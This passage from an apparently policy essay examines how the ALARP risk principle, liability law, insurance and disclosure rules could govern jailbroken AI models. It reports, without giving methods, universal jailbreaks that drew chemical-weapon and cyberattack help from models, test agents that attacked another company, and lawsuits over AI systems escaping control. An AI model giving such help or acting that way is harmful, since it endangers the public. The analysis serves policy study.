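The testers may also lack independence. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November, officials at CAISI, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A testing body that answers to the people making the political decision is less likely to tell them that a jailbreak is minor, or that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

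No government appears to have taken another public model offline over a jailbreak since July.

### Who else could decide

Other governments have laws that might apply to the next serious jailbreak, but their powers differ a great deal.

| Place | Power to take a model offline? | Main legal wording |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, since August 2026 | "Serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
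| California | No, under its frontier AI law | "Foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe |
| New York | Apparently not | "Unreasonable risk" in the original bill, apparently since removed |
| United Kingdom | Apparently not for general-purpose models | ALARP, but with no AI regulator to apply it |

The European Commission has the clearest authority. Through its AI Office, it can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. It gained these enforcement powers on 2 August (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*), so it could not have used them against Fable 5 in June.

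Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask for safeguards when its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". This wording leaves room to consider cost, though it doesn't require gross disproportion. EU law has a general principle that official measures must be proportionate, so a developer could argue in court that a recall was excessive when a patch would have been enough. If the developer had signed the Code of Practice, the Commission could also hold the developer to its own criteria for acceptable risk.

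The Commission has started to use these powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents. That warning concerned models misbehaving on their own, not users jailbreaking them. The Commission has not yet shown publicly how it would judge a jailbreak.

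California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute, in one of several listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Like most companies' policies, this definition specifies a level of harm but no probability. Most categories of reportable incident require actual harm, so developers would probably not have to report a jailbreak that researchers found before anyone used it.

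Supporters of the marginal view disagree about whether the baseline should include other AI models. SB 53 leaves them out. It disregards the risk from information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A developer could therefore point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot, so Anthropic's finding that GPT-5.5 could do the same as Fable 5 would not have been a defence.

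New York came closest to setting a direct legal test of whether a model is safe enough to release. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court might have weighed that risk against the burden of precautions, much as British courts do, though without favouring safety in the same way. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, and the ban appears to have been dropped. The remaining law mostly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

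Even these state laws may not last. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override some state laws.

Britain has the ALARP test, but apparently nobody has the job of applying it to general-purpose models. AISI has some of the world's most experienced jailbreak testers, and its findings would be valuable evidence in an ALARP assessment. But it depends on developers for access and has no evident power to make them fix what it finds. When the US government cut off foreign users' access to a model in June, AISI could no longer study it, even though the model had been available to the British public.

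HSE might be able to regulate some jailbreak risk under the 1974 Act, which requires employers to protect the public and their own workers, so far as is reasonably practicable, from health and safety risks created by their business. A lawyer could argue that this duty already covers a developer that runs its models from Britain. HSE does not appear to have tried the argument, and Parliament wrote the Act with factories and building sites in mind. The Act would be even harder to use against an American company with its computers abroad, and most of the relevant developers are abroad.

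## Who bears the residual risk

ALARP limits how far a developer must go in reducing the risk of jailbreaks. Someone still has to live with the remaining risk, pay for any harm it causes, and decide whom to warn about known weaknesses. These burdens can fall on different people.

| Burden | At a British chemical plant | For a jailbroken model |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk | The operator, by law | The developer, largely by choice |
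| Living with what remains | Workers and neighbours | Potentially anyone |
| Paying for harm | The operator and its insurer, at least if the operator was careless | Unsettled, so often the victims |
| Knowing about weaknesses | The operator and the regulator, with some information for neighbours | Mainly the developer and whoever found the jailbreak |

ALARP settles only the first of these. Once a company has done everything reasonably practicable, it has met its duty, and the public bears the remaining risk.

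### Risk without consent

A jailbroken model can harm people who have never used AI. For example, a hospital may have to cancel a patient's operation after a ransomware attack that the model helped carry out. The patient did not agree to this risk and could not have avoided it. She may benefit from AI indirectly, such as through a medicine that a model helped develop, but nobody asked her whether that benefit was a fair exchange for the risk.

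HSE's 1992 guidance on nuclear power illustrated this problem with a dam, which endangers the people living nearby while people further away share the benefits. It also observed that people expect the risks from other people's activities to be kept much lower than the risks from their own. HSE concluded that experts alone should not decide whether a risk is tolerable, and that those who bear it should have a say through public discussion, elected institutions and the courts.

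In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE quantified part of this concern. It reasoned that everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection, however much others would gain from ignoring it.

| Risk of death | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| To a worker | Intolerable above about 1 in 1,000 a year |
| To a member of the public | Intolerable above about 1 in 10,000 a year |
| To either | Broadly acceptable below about 1 in 1 million a year |
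| From one accident that kills 50 or more | Intolerable if more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year |

The limit is ten times stricter for the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE says these limits rarely matter in practice, because most British industries keep risks well below them. It also looks beyond average risk. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed only about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, but HSE still took firm action against landlords who endangered their tenants to avoid paying for simple safety checks.

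The limits on individual risk make sense when a hazard threatens a few thousand neighbours. If a plant exposed 5,000 people to a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, it would kill one of them every two years on average. If an AI model exposed all 8 billion people to the same risk, it would kill 800,000 a year.

A risk from AI can also fall within the limit for individuals but exceed the limit for large accidents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought more capable language models could raise the annual chance of an epidemic killing over 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points. At that probability, 100,000 deaths spread across the world's population would add about 1 in 7 million to each person's annual risk of death, which is well inside the broadly acceptable region. But a 1.2% annual chance is 60 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people.

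This comparison is rough, partly because HSE says its 50-death guideline applies directly only to major industrial sites. Still, averaging the risk of a catastrophe over everyone can make it look trivial, so a limit for AI would have to cover both the risk to each person and societal risk, meaning the risk of a single event that harms many people.

People near a plant also have protections that the potential victims of AI misuse lack. HSE advises against most new housing where a resident's risk of death from the plant would exceed 10 in a million a year, so planners can keep people at a distance, but distance doesn't protect people from the misuse of an AI model. Neighbours can also speak at a public inquiry, whereas someone in Kenya has no say in whether an American company releases a model.

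### Suing the developer

An attacker who harms thousands of people will rarely have the money to compensate them, so victims would probably sue the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their harm.

The attacker's crime makes it difficult to hold the developer liable. English courts are generally reluctant to make one person pay for what another deliberately did, though there are exceptions. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), Britain's highest court held that the government could be liable when careless officers let young offenders escape and damage a yacht. American courts often ask whether the crime was foreseeable. A developer would struggle to deny that jailbreaks are foreseeable, because it builds safeguards against them.

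Foreseeability is already central to a case about AI agents acting on their own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. It argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's unsafe experiments. But the attack did not involve a human criminal misusing the models, so a win for California would help jailbreak victims only a little.

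Victims would probably find causation even harder to prove. They would need evidence that the attack would have failed, or done less damage, without the model's help. The developer could reply that the attacker would have used another model, which is the marginal view used as a legal defence.

Meeting an ALARP standard would also help the developer in court. In Britain, breaching the general duties in the 1974 Act is a crime but does not by itself let victims sue, so they would have to sue for negligence. Compliance with a regulator's standard is good evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive. Because ALARP gives safety more weight than an ordinary comparison of cost and risk does, it would be hard to show that a developer that met the standard was careless. If the negligence claim failed, the victims of the residual risk would get nothing from the developer.

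Strict liability would close this gap by making the developer pay for harm whether or not it was careless. It would also give the developer a financial reason to keep improving its safeguards after it met the ALARP standard.

The EU has moved in this direction with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. The directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and the manufacturer's liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

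Victims of a jailbreak would still have to show that the model was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect a model that cannot be jailbroken. The directive's preamble also says that information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a dangerous answer falls outside the law.

### The Illinois bill to limit liability

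In February 2026, an Illinois senator proposed moving in the opposite direction. Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing what would be a crime without meaningful human intervention. The bill would therefore have protected a developer if someone used its jailbroken model to start an epidemic, but apparently not if a human used the model to direct a ransomware campaign.

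To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it and publish a report on each new model. The developer lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill required the protocol to include risk thresholds but did not specify how strict they should be.

If a developer carelessly overlooked a cheap fix for a jailbreak and an attacker used the model to kill 1,000 people with a biological weapon, the developer would have broken an ALARP duty. Under SB 3444, however, it would have owed the victims nothing unless it had been reckless. The protection also applied only once the harm reached a certain scale, so victims could have sued if an attack injured 99 people but not if it injured 100. California already requires large developers to publish their safety plans without offering immunity in return, which weakens a possible argument for the bill, that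 it rewarded developers for publishing them.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in April. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a WIRED report in which several policy experts called the bill more extreme than those OpenAI had supported before. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied against the bill, that a spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and that OpenAI retreated from its support after a public backlash. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that on 22 May, the last of several deadlines, the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills.

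Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261. Fortune (2026) reported that the bill would require published safety plans and incident reports, and would make developers liable for certain harms to children. It would do more to inform the public about catastrophic risks than to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. A third proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

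### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Businesses usually insure against claims that could ruin them. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is "effectively prohibited".

The largest AI developers have so far been an exception. According to EconoFact, which cites a 2025 Financial Times report, OpenAI had been unable to buy as much insurance as its potential lawsuits might require. Insurers had too little data on AI incidents to predict their losses, and some AI companies considered setting aside investors' money instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has since introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which can leave smaller businesses that use AI without cover.

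Insurers had similar trouble with hacking in the 2010s. According to Semafor, they suffered massive losses, then raised premiums, narrowed their coverage and built better models of the risk. They could respond the same way to fraud and hacking done with jailbroken models. They could also charge a developer more if its model is easy to jailbreak, which would reward better safeguards without a regulator having to set a disproportion factor.

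Epidemics are different, because they don't produce the frequent small losses that insurers learn from. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors, before selling shares to the public, that insurance might not cover catastrophic losses from AI. An epidemic that killed 10 million people would do £12.5 trillion of harm at HSE's old value of £1.25 million per death. No company could pay that, so even strict liability would leave most of the loss with the victims.

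Governments faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners buy private insurance and must also pay into a shared fund if any of them has a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. British law makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, so victims of a moderate accident can expect to be paid. A shared fund might work well for jailbreaks too, since each developer would have a financial interest in its competitors' safeguards.

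Capping the nuclear industry's liability also leaves victims or taxpayers to bear any loss above the cap. This gives the industry a hidden subsidy and less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Congress meant the Price-Anderson Act, which sets the US cap, to be temporary, but it remains in force almost 70 years later. Removing the cap does not solve the problem. Japan set no limit on what the owner of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 disaster, but the government still had to rescue the company. SB 3444 would have capped AI developers' liability at zero without requiring them to buy insurance or contribute to a fund.

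### Asking a court to stop development

Money cannot compensate people who have died, so some groups want courts to act before a catastrophe. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

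The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
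- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Most of this concerns models acting on their own. Jailbreaks are relevant mainly to the third practice, because the plaintiffs count AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons among the catastrophic risks.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. These statements are good evidence that the companies foresee serious harm, but much weaker evidence of how likely it is, because Amodei's figure is a guess.

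An injunction would protect people who never agreed to the risk, including those who could never prove who harmed them. But it would leave one judge to decide how much risk the public should tolerate, and it would not bind developers in China or remove open models that people have already downloaded.

State governments have brought narrower cases. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and argued that rules should apply to the whole industry. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Personal liability could influence the people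 who make release decisions, though one person's fortune would cover little of the damage from a mass attack.

### Who hears about a known jailbreak

Investors have a legal right to hear about risks to their money. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its share filing to risk factors, including the chance that people use AI to build deadly weapons (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Chakravorti objected that the company told everyone else very little (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). In Britain, operators of the most hazardous chemical sites must tell people nearby what could go wrong and what to do about it.

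Information about particular jailbreaks is harder to share. Barton-Cooper of MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave of FAR.AI found in August 2026 that many developers had no proper way to receive reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business excluded jailbreaks from any programme they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now part of SpaceX, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

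OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the company's programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid researchers to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may report it to more than one of them.

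These companies also grade the reports themselves, usually by criteria that outsiders cannot see. A company that advertises how well its model withstands attack has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. The problem remains even when safeguards are good. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, though it was one of the two models that FAR.AI had been unable to break.

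Anthropic's newer jailbreak programme is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company created the programme after the government suspended Fable 5, which suggests that outside pressure works. But it pays nothing and covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

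Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid recording its models' risks because the record could help victims prove negligence. This is plausible, though an unanswered email could equally mean that the company is disorganised. An ALARP duty would weaken the incentive to avoid keeping records, because without them the developer could not justify rejecting a safeguard.

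Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, since unskilled attackers can copy a published method. They want confidentiality to last only a limited period, after which researchers could describe their work in general terms. Governments and other affected developers would hear about the jailbreak immediately.

Software companies have used a similar system since 1988, when an American centre called CERT/CC began taking reports of flaws and coordinating their repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house for jailbreaks that would also grade each one, pay the finder and publish statistics on how quickly developers respond. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC.

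Keeping a jailbreak secret makes less sense for an open-weight model, because waiting until every downloaded copy is fixed could mean staying silent forever. A better approach would be to warn likely targets, such as hospitals and companies that sell synthetic DNA, and to publish how serious the jailbreak is without explaining how it works.

### What a fair allocation would need

Under ALARP, a fair allocation of residual risk would require an independent review of the developer's reasons for tolerating it, and strict liability for the harm that remains. Compulsory insurance would back that liability, with a public or industry fund for losses too large to insure. Otherwise, the public would bear the risk and also pay for the losses. The regulator would need to see every serious jailbreak report, including those the developer had dismissed.

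A public body would have to set any fixed limits, and it would need a way to hear from the people at risk. Because an attack could happen anywhere, governments would have to agree on at least the limit for catastrophic events. People harmed by a model that stayed within the limits would still need strict liability and a fund to compensate them.

The marginal view makes compensation hardest to arrange. If five models could each have given an attacker the same help, each developer can say that its model added nothing because the other four were available, and the victims go uncompensated. California's highest court faced a related problem in *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. The court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to market share. AI developers could contribute to a fund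 on a similar basis, perhaps adjusted for how easily testers can jailbreak each model. They would also have to report jailbreaks to a common body, since nobody can tell what one model adds without knowing what attackers can get from the others.

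## Does ALARP fit a hazard that grows with capability?

A chemical plant usually holds much the same substances from one year to the next. AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones, which may also be more useful to attackers. Better safeguards don't necessarily make up for this. If a new generation makes each successful misuse ten times as harmful, and better safeguards halve the chance of success, expected harm still rises fivefold:

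**change in expected harm = 10 × ½ = 5**

The table shows this pattern across four generations of an invented model that attracts one serious attempt at misuse a year. The last column assumes a value of £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10.

| Generation | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths a year | Spending limit for a measure that halves the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
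| 1 | 10% | 10 | 1 | £10 million a year |
| 2 | 5% | 100 | 5 | £50 million |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1,000 | 25 | £250 million |
| 4 | 1.25% | 10,000 | 125 | £1.25 billion |

The tenfold growth is only an assumption, and safeguards sometimes improve much faster than this. Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded less than a tenth as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. If a developer could repeat that improvement with each generation, expected harm would fall slightly. But harm can grow in jumps. A novice may get almost no use from a model that explains nine of the ten steps in an attack, but be able to kill people with one that explains all ten.

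### The case that ALARP copes

Under ALARP, how much a company must spend on a safety measure depends on the harm the measure would prevent. In the table, expected deaths rise 125-fold, and so does the spending limit. A safeguard that was too expensive for the first model could therefore be compulsory for the fourth without any change in the law.

The disproportion factor can also rise with the risk, as it did in HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites. If a regulator used a factor of 2 for the first model and 10 for the fourth, the limit would rise from £2 million to £1.25 billion.

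The duty also continues as the hazard changes. Nuclear operators must carry out periodic safety reviews, comparing an old plant with modern standards. ONR expects each review to look at least ten years ahead for anything foreseeable that could make the plant less safe. AI developers could hold such reviews far more often and use them to plan for the abilities they expect in their next model.

ONR is stricter about new designs than about old plants. Its policy requires a new reactor design to be at least as safe as a comparable plant already operating or under construction anywhere in the world. If a regulator required each AI model to be at least as safe as its predecessor, the developer in the table could not release its second model. ONR's policy goes beyond the legal ALARP test, and a developer could argue that a far more capable model is not comparable with the old one. Still, the policy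 is a useful precedent for stopping risk from rising with each generation.

Developers that host their own models also have an advantage over some nuclear operators. ONR recognises that shutting down a plant does not always reduce the risk, for example when the plant stores a large amount of hazardous material. A developer can patch a hosted model or switch it off.

For these reasons, ALARP suits a changing hazard better than a fixed list of safeguards does. But a higher spending limit reduces risk only if the extra money can buy effective safeguards.

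### When every reasonable measure is not enough

Suppose the developer of the fourth model has adopted every safeguard anyone knows how to build. The £1.25 billion limit then has no effect, because the only further measure is to withdraw the model. The developer may have met its ALARP duty even though it expects 125 deaths a year.

Withdrawing a model also becomes more expensive as capability grows. If each generation earns ten times as much as the last while expected harm rises only fivefold, the developer's argument against withdrawal gets stronger even as the danger to the public grows.

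In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE wrote that weighing costs against benefits puts no upper limit on risk, and that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Its framework therefore has an unacceptable region, where benefits normally cannot justify an activity.

People who apply ALARP to AI can easily forget this step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) urges AI developers to learn more from established safety engineering. Its short passage on ALARP says that a developer might deploy a model once further reductions in risk would be grossly disproportionate, but doesn't mention an upper limit. Under that version of ALARP, the developer could release the fourth model.

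Even in Britain, the upper limit is not absolute. ONR points out that there is no legal duty to make risks tolerable. Apart from some legal limits on radiation doses, the boundaries between the regions are the regulator's policy. ONR may let a plant keep running above the limit if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a clear plan to reduce it later.

An AI developer could make the same argument, that no better safeguard exists yet but its researchers are working on one. A regulator should usually reject this for a hosted model. ONR says it should allow a plant to run at such high risk only if there is no alternative, and a developer can nearly always switch the model off instead.

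British safety law contains few outright bans. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that employers found very hard to keep away from workers. HSE would consider a ban if nobody could be confident that any control would work in practice, or if the public rejected an activity that experts thought was under control. A model that could help a novice start an epidemic, and that testers could always jailbreak, would be a strong candidate for a ban on the first ground.

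### What a limit for mass deaths might look like

One way to extend HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, 1 in 5,000 a year, to larger disasters is to keep the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths constant:

**1/5,000 × 50 = 0.01**

For 100,000 deaths, the limit would then be 0.01 ÷ 100,000, or 1 in 10 million a year.

The nuclear regulator is stricter. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) sets the limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people at 1 in 100,000 a year for each site. The table extends both limits in the same way. Only the figures in bold come from the regulators.

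| Deaths | Yearly limit based on HSE's figure | Yearly limit based on ONR's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | **1 in 5,000** | 1 in 50,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | **1 in 100,000** |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate for an epidemic this deadly was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with more capable language models. These estimates are 30,000 and 150,000 times the limit based on HSE's figure, but they cover every human cause, including attacks that don't involve AI, while HSE's limit applies to a single site.

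The increase of 1.2 percentage points is a better measure of what AI adds. It is 120,000 times the limit, though it covers all language models together. If one developer were responsible for 1% of the increase, and the experts had overestimated the increase a hundredfold, that developer's share would still be 12 times the limit.

It is harder to say whether the limit means anything for a disaster this large. HSE has extended its 50-death figure, but not this far. Its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites kept frequency times deaths constant, as the table does. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the resulting graph, which covers only 1 to 1,000 deaths. In that guidance, HSE called risks above the line "uncomfortably high", and its policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk.

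HSE based the original figure on a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from these plants to be just tolerable after improvements. That judgment is little help in deciding how much epidemic risk the world should accept.

Regulators also disagree widely about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that put the limit for accidents killing 1,000 people at 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, and 1 in a billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A regulator that considers one large disaster worse than many small ones with the same total deaths would lower the limit faster than the death toll rises. If the limit fell with the square of the number of deaths, HSE's figure would imply a limit of 1 in 20 billion for 100,000 deaths.

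The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the AI risk expected by experts would be far too high by the standards of British industry, but it gives little support for 1 in 10 million as the right limit. The experts' 0.3% baseline is already far above that limit, so the world may have been exceeding it for years.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

A misused model might kill ten people or ten million. To calculate the benefit of a safeguard, a developer has to average over possible death tolls, and this average may depend almost entirely on disasters that have never happened.

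Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that misuse kills at least one person. The table shows the expected number of deaths under two assumptions about how quickly the chance of an attack falls as the death toll rises. In the middle column, an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is 1,000 times less likely than one that kills at least one. In the right-hand column, it is only about 32 times less likely, because the chance falls with the square root of the death toll.

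| Largest death toll considered possible | Expected deaths a year, chance falls quickly | Expected deaths a year, chance falls slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 1 million | 1.5 | 200 |
| 8 billion | 2.4 | 17,900 |

Raising the maximum from 1,000 deaths to the whole world's population only triples the average when the chance falls quickly, but increases it nearly 2,900-fold when the chance falls slowly. In the slow case, at £2 million per death and a factor of 10, the most a developer would have to pay to eliminate the risk rises from about £120 million to £360 billion a year. Thirty years of records would contain only about three fatal attacks, too few to show which column is right.

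The economist Martin Weitzman made a more extreme version of this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that because scientists have limited evidence about how bad warming could get, the range of outcomes has a "fat tail", meaning that the chance of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. He also used a standard economic formula in which a loss hurts more the less people have left, without limit as they approach having nothing. Harm can then grow faster than its probability shrinks, so the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". He thought that a cost-benefit analysis that ignores the tail could be badly misleading, but he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change.

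William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the infinite result depends on special assumptions. The formula implies that people would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything, but they don't behave that way. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011), Robert Pindyck showed that the result becomes finite if there is a limit to how much a loss can hurt. He added that the world faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend most of its income to prevent each one.

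Nordhaus and Pindyck raise good objections to an infinite answer. An AI-assisted attack cannot kill more people than are alive, so the expected number of deaths is finite. But the table already includes that maximum, and the average still varies enormously, so a developer still has no stable number to put into an ALARP calculation.

Feakins and colleagues describe a similar problem, writing that the severity appears to be infinite if there is even a negligible chance that a model will cause an existential catastrophe. They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop once the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That cannot work as a calculation, since no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. It could work if a regulator judged the developer's safeguards against good practice without calculating an average.

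When the likelihood of an event is very uncertain, HSE's procedure is to assume that it will happen and concentrate on the consequences. For AI, this would direct attention to measures that limit the damage, such as detecting an outbreak early. But HSE warns that decisions based on worst cases can cause needless alarm and disproportionate cost.

Pessimism can even lead to too few safety measures. ONR notes that very cautious assumptions about severe accidents may wrongly suggest that no further measure is worthwhile. For example, a developer that assumes every attacker is a government with unlimited resources may conclude that a new classifier would achieve nothing, even though it would stop most amateurs.

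### Many models in many countries

HSE's 50-death limit applies to a single major activity, such as everything one company controls on one site. If 20 sites in the country were each at the limit, one of them would have an accident that large about once every 250 years on average. The risks allowed by limits for individual AI models would add up in a similar way.

Industry has ways to limit the total risk from several sources. According to Stanley and colleagues, companies commonly make the target for one type of accident ten times stricter, to leave room for about ten others on the same site. Koessler and colleagues report that American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic releases and blast. Regulators replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined. A government could likewise set a total limit for AI misuse and give each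 developer a share.

Dividing the total is harder for AI than for factories, because attackers can switch between models. Adding up the risks from five equally helpful models could count the same attacker five times.

An ordinary ALARP assessment would not solve this problem. When ONR judges whether a risk is ALARP, it considers only what the duty holder controls. It treats effects on other companies' sites as "strategic factors", which it can consider later when deciding what action to take.

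Risk limits defined by national borders or by year also fit AI badly. The American limit for the societal risk of nuclear power counts people within 50 miles of a plant, but someone can use an AI model to attack a target anywhere. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits for AI may need to cover harm worldwide. They also point out that a one-year limit would suit companies' planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Over those years, an attacker might use several generations of models from different companies, so no single developer's assessment would cover the whole attack.

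### Models that nobody can recall

A continuing duty to reduce risk is useful only while the developer can still do something about it, and nobody can recall published weights.

HSE has faced hazards that were already too widespread for a ban to solve the problem, and gives the example of asbestos, which workers must remove from old buildings before demolition. Nobody can find every copy of a computer file, though, the way workers can find the asbestos in a building.

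The danger can also grow after release. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of advanced AI depend on how people prompt it and which tools and other systems they connect to it. An attacker may therefore get more from the same weights two years after release than on the day itself, and the developer has to allow for this in advance.

Suppose a developer reassesses its hosted model every three months, while a published model stays useful to attackers for five years. The decision to publish covers a period 20 times as long. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the developer could justify spending 20 times as much on a safeguard built permanently into the weights as on one that lasted only until the next reassessment. This may overstate the difference, because an old model usually adds less risk once better ones are available.

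Under ONR's draft, operators who plan an unusual activity that temporarily raises the risk should consider how to reverse it or regain control if something goes wrong. By the same reasoning, a developer that publishes weights needs stronger evidence of safety beforehand than one that hosts a similar model, because it cannot reverse the release.

### Possible repairs

The most direct fix is to cap the total risk and apply ALARP below the cap. This would work only if a regulator could tell whether the risk exceeded the cap and governments cooperated to enforce it. No test could directly confirm that a model's risk was below 1 in 10 million a year.

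ONR's draft suggests a way to rely less on such numbers. Nuclear operators should show that they have "practically eliminated" accidents that could release a large amount of radioactive material. They can show either that such an accident is physically impossible or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. In the second case, they need engineering evidence as well as probabilities. An AI developer might show that its model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, or that the attacker would have to defeat several independent barriers.

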